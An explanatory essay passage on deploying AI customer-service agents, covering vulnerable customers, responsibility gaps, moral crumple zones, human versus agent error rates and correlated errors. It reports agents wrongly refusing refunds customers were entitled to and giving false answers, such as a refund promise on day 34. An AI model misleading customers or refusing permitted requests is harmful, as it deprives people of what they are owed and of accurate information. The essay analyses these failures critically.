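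An agent that questions every customer about their health or money is somewhat open to the objection that a business isn't a social worker and that many people would resent being treated as fragile. The objection is weaker when a company makes its answers safer for everyone.

Making answers safer for everyone is also more practical than trying to identify vulnerable customers. The FCA defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm doesn't take appropriate care. In its 2024 survey, about half of UK adults had at least one characteristic of vulnerability, such as poor health or low financial resilience. An agent would miss many of these people because they often don't mention their situation.

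A company could instead show a fixed line of text after every refusal, outside the model's control, with a button that sends the case to a person. If the agent refuses 2,000 requests a month and 5% of customers press the button, staff have 100 cases to review, which takes about 17 hours at ten minutes each. The button won't help customers who are too ashamed to press it, but those who do press it won't need to know whom to call or what to say.

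### Who is responsible when nobody chose the words

If an employee tells a customer something false, the company can ask them why. But nobody at the retailer wrote the agent's message promising a refund on day 34. The person who wrote the returns policy wrote the opposite, and the model's developers may not know the retailer exists.

Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), many years before customer service ran on language models. His argument goes roughly like this:

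1. We can fairly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and had control over it.
2. A machine that learns acts on rules that its makers didn't write and often can't predict.
3. For some of what such a machine does, nobody has enough knowledge and control, so it would be unjust to blame the maker or the operator.

Matthias thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

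The first step looks too strict. A man who drives through a village at twice the speed limit doesn't know whom he will hit, but we blame him for taking the risk. The retailer can't know which customers its agent will mislead, but if its tests show an error rate of 0.2%, it knows the agent will mislead about 100 customers a month and has decided to go ahead.

Other philosophers reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that a responsibility gap will open only if people choose to design and manage the technology in a way that leaves nobody accountable. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argued that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with such machines.

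These replies don't fully answer Matthias's worry. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are several gaps, including one in blame and one in the ability to explain a decision to the people it affects. The retailer can accept blame for launching the agent and pay the refund, yet still be unable to tell the customer why the agent said yes to them and no to the next person. A customer who only wants their money back may not care about the explanation, but someone who lost their home after bad mortgage advice probably will.

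Too many people are often responsible for an AI agent. After the eating disorders chatbot Tessa failed, the charity and the company that operated the chatbot each said the other was responsible.

Another danger is that people will blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that height, stalled the aircraft. Public attention then focused on their mistakes.

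In customer service, the crumple zone might be the employee who approves 300 refunds a day and misses the one she should have refused. It might also be the person who takes over a chat and has to tell the customer that the agent's promise was false.

But the person nearest to the system is sometimes at fault. When one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, US investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and they also faulted Uber's safety culture. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company. She may have deserved blame, and Elish may still be right that the company escaped it.

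A fair test for blaming a reviewer is whether a careful person in the same job would have caught the error. A company can measure this by planting known faults in its review queue. If its best reviewers miss 30% of them, it can't reasonably discipline someone for missing one real fault, and it should give reviewers fewer cases or more time. Naming one manager as the agent's owner is similarly fair if that manager can delay the launch and switch the agent off.

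When a customer-facing agent gives a wrong answer, often no employee was involved closely enough to be blamed. The company can then blame the bot, even though the company chose to use it.

### Human staff make mistakes too

Supporters of these agents can fairly reply to much of this that the alternative to an imperfect agent is usually an imperfect employee, or a long wait for one. Charles Richmond, for example, lost six months of his disability pension because office staff gave him outdated advice.

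Having a person check an AI agent's answers doesn't guarantee that they are right, because human error rates can be high. In 2004 the US Government Accountability Office made 420 calls to the Medicare helpline to ask six questions. Staff answered 61% of the calls accurately and 29% inaccurately, and the remaining 10% got no answer. The test is more than twenty years old and concerned complicated health insurance rules, so it isn't a fair benchmark for a shop.

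Better evidence would come from having staff and an agent answer the same questions, with graders counting the errors without knowing who gave each answer. Few companies publish such comparisons. The payments company Klarna came fairly close in February 2024, when it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month. It said customers were as satisfied as with human staff and made 25% fewer repeat enquiries. But repeat enquiries also fall when customers give up, and the assistant may have received simpler questions. In 2025 Klarna's chief executive said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people for customer service again.

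The case for access is stronger. In the 2021 fiscal year, the US tax authority received about 282 million phone calls, and its staff answered about 11% of them. Delay can also do lasting harm. Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li found in 2019 that when the US Social Security Administration closed a field office, the number of people receiving disability benefits in the surrounding area fell by 16%. Crowding at neighbouring offices seemed to contribute more to the fall than longer journeys did.

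In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, a human helpline reaches 400 and gives wrong answers to 5% of those. An agent reaches all 1,000 and gives wrong answers to 8%.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human helpline | 380 | 20 | 600 |
| Agent | 920 | 80 | 0 |

The agent helps 540 more people and misleads 60 more. If giving no answer counts as neither good nor bad, the agent does more good unless a wrong answer is more than nine times as bad as a right answer is good ($540/60 = 9$). A wrong delivery time surely isn't that bad, but a wrong answer about mixing two medicines easily could be, and a clinic would do better to let those callers wait for a nurse.

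The comparison also assumes that leaving the 600 callers unanswered is unavoidable. It may be for a charity or a poor country's health service. But a profitable company decides how many people to employ, and one that cuts its staff can't use the resulting queue to justify its agent.

A company can also use a model without letting it answer customers on its own. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support workers, some of whom received suggested replies from a language model. Those with suggestions resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the less experienced workers improved in both speed and quality. A company can therefore shorten long queues somewhat while a person still decides what to send, though that person may come to trust the suggestions too much.

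### One mistake in thousands of conversations

An agent can have the same average error rate as human staff but be far more likely to mislead every customer. Suppose a shop has 100 employees, each with an independent 2% chance of misunderstanding the refund deadline, who evenly share 3,000 conversations about it a month. On average, two employees get it wrong and mislead about 60 customers. Now suppose one agent replaces them, with a 2% chance of misunderstanding the deadline and repeating the mistake in every conversation. The expected number of misled customers is still 60, but there is a 98% chance that the agent misleads none and a 2% chance that it misleads all 3,000.

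If $p$ is the chance of misunderstanding the rule and $m$ is the number of independent people or systems answering, the standard deviation of the share of customers misled is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

This gives 1.4 percentage points for the 100 employees and 14 for the single agent.

The difference between employees' errors and an AI agent's errors is smaller than it may seem. Employees who learn from the same manual can all repeat its mistakes, and an agent's answers can vary. New York City's chatbot, for example, gave one journalist the right answer about housing vouchers and ten others the wrong one. If several shops rent the same model, some of its errors may appear in all of them at once.

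A customer who doubts an employee's refusal can call again and speak to someone else. If each employee has an independent 2% chance of being wrong about the rule, the chance that both are wrong is 0.04%. Asking an AI agent again helps much less if it has misread the rule, because its second answer will probably match the first. The repeated answer may convince the customer that the refusal was right.

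When an agent repeats the same mistake, one correction to its documents may fix every later answer, whereas a shop with 100 employees has to find and retrain the two who are wrong. The shop can also search the agent's saved conversations for customers who got the wrong answer.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long an error in a central system can last. The scheme used a simple formula, not a language model, that averaged people's annual income to decide whether they had been overpaid benefits. It ran for more than four years despite many complaints. A judge found in 2021 that the government had wrongly recovered A$751 million from 381,000 people. The government could repay them because it had records of what it had taken. But a shop whose AI agent wrongly refused refunds would have to read the conversations to work out who had been entitled to a refund, then write to customers who had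 stopped asking.
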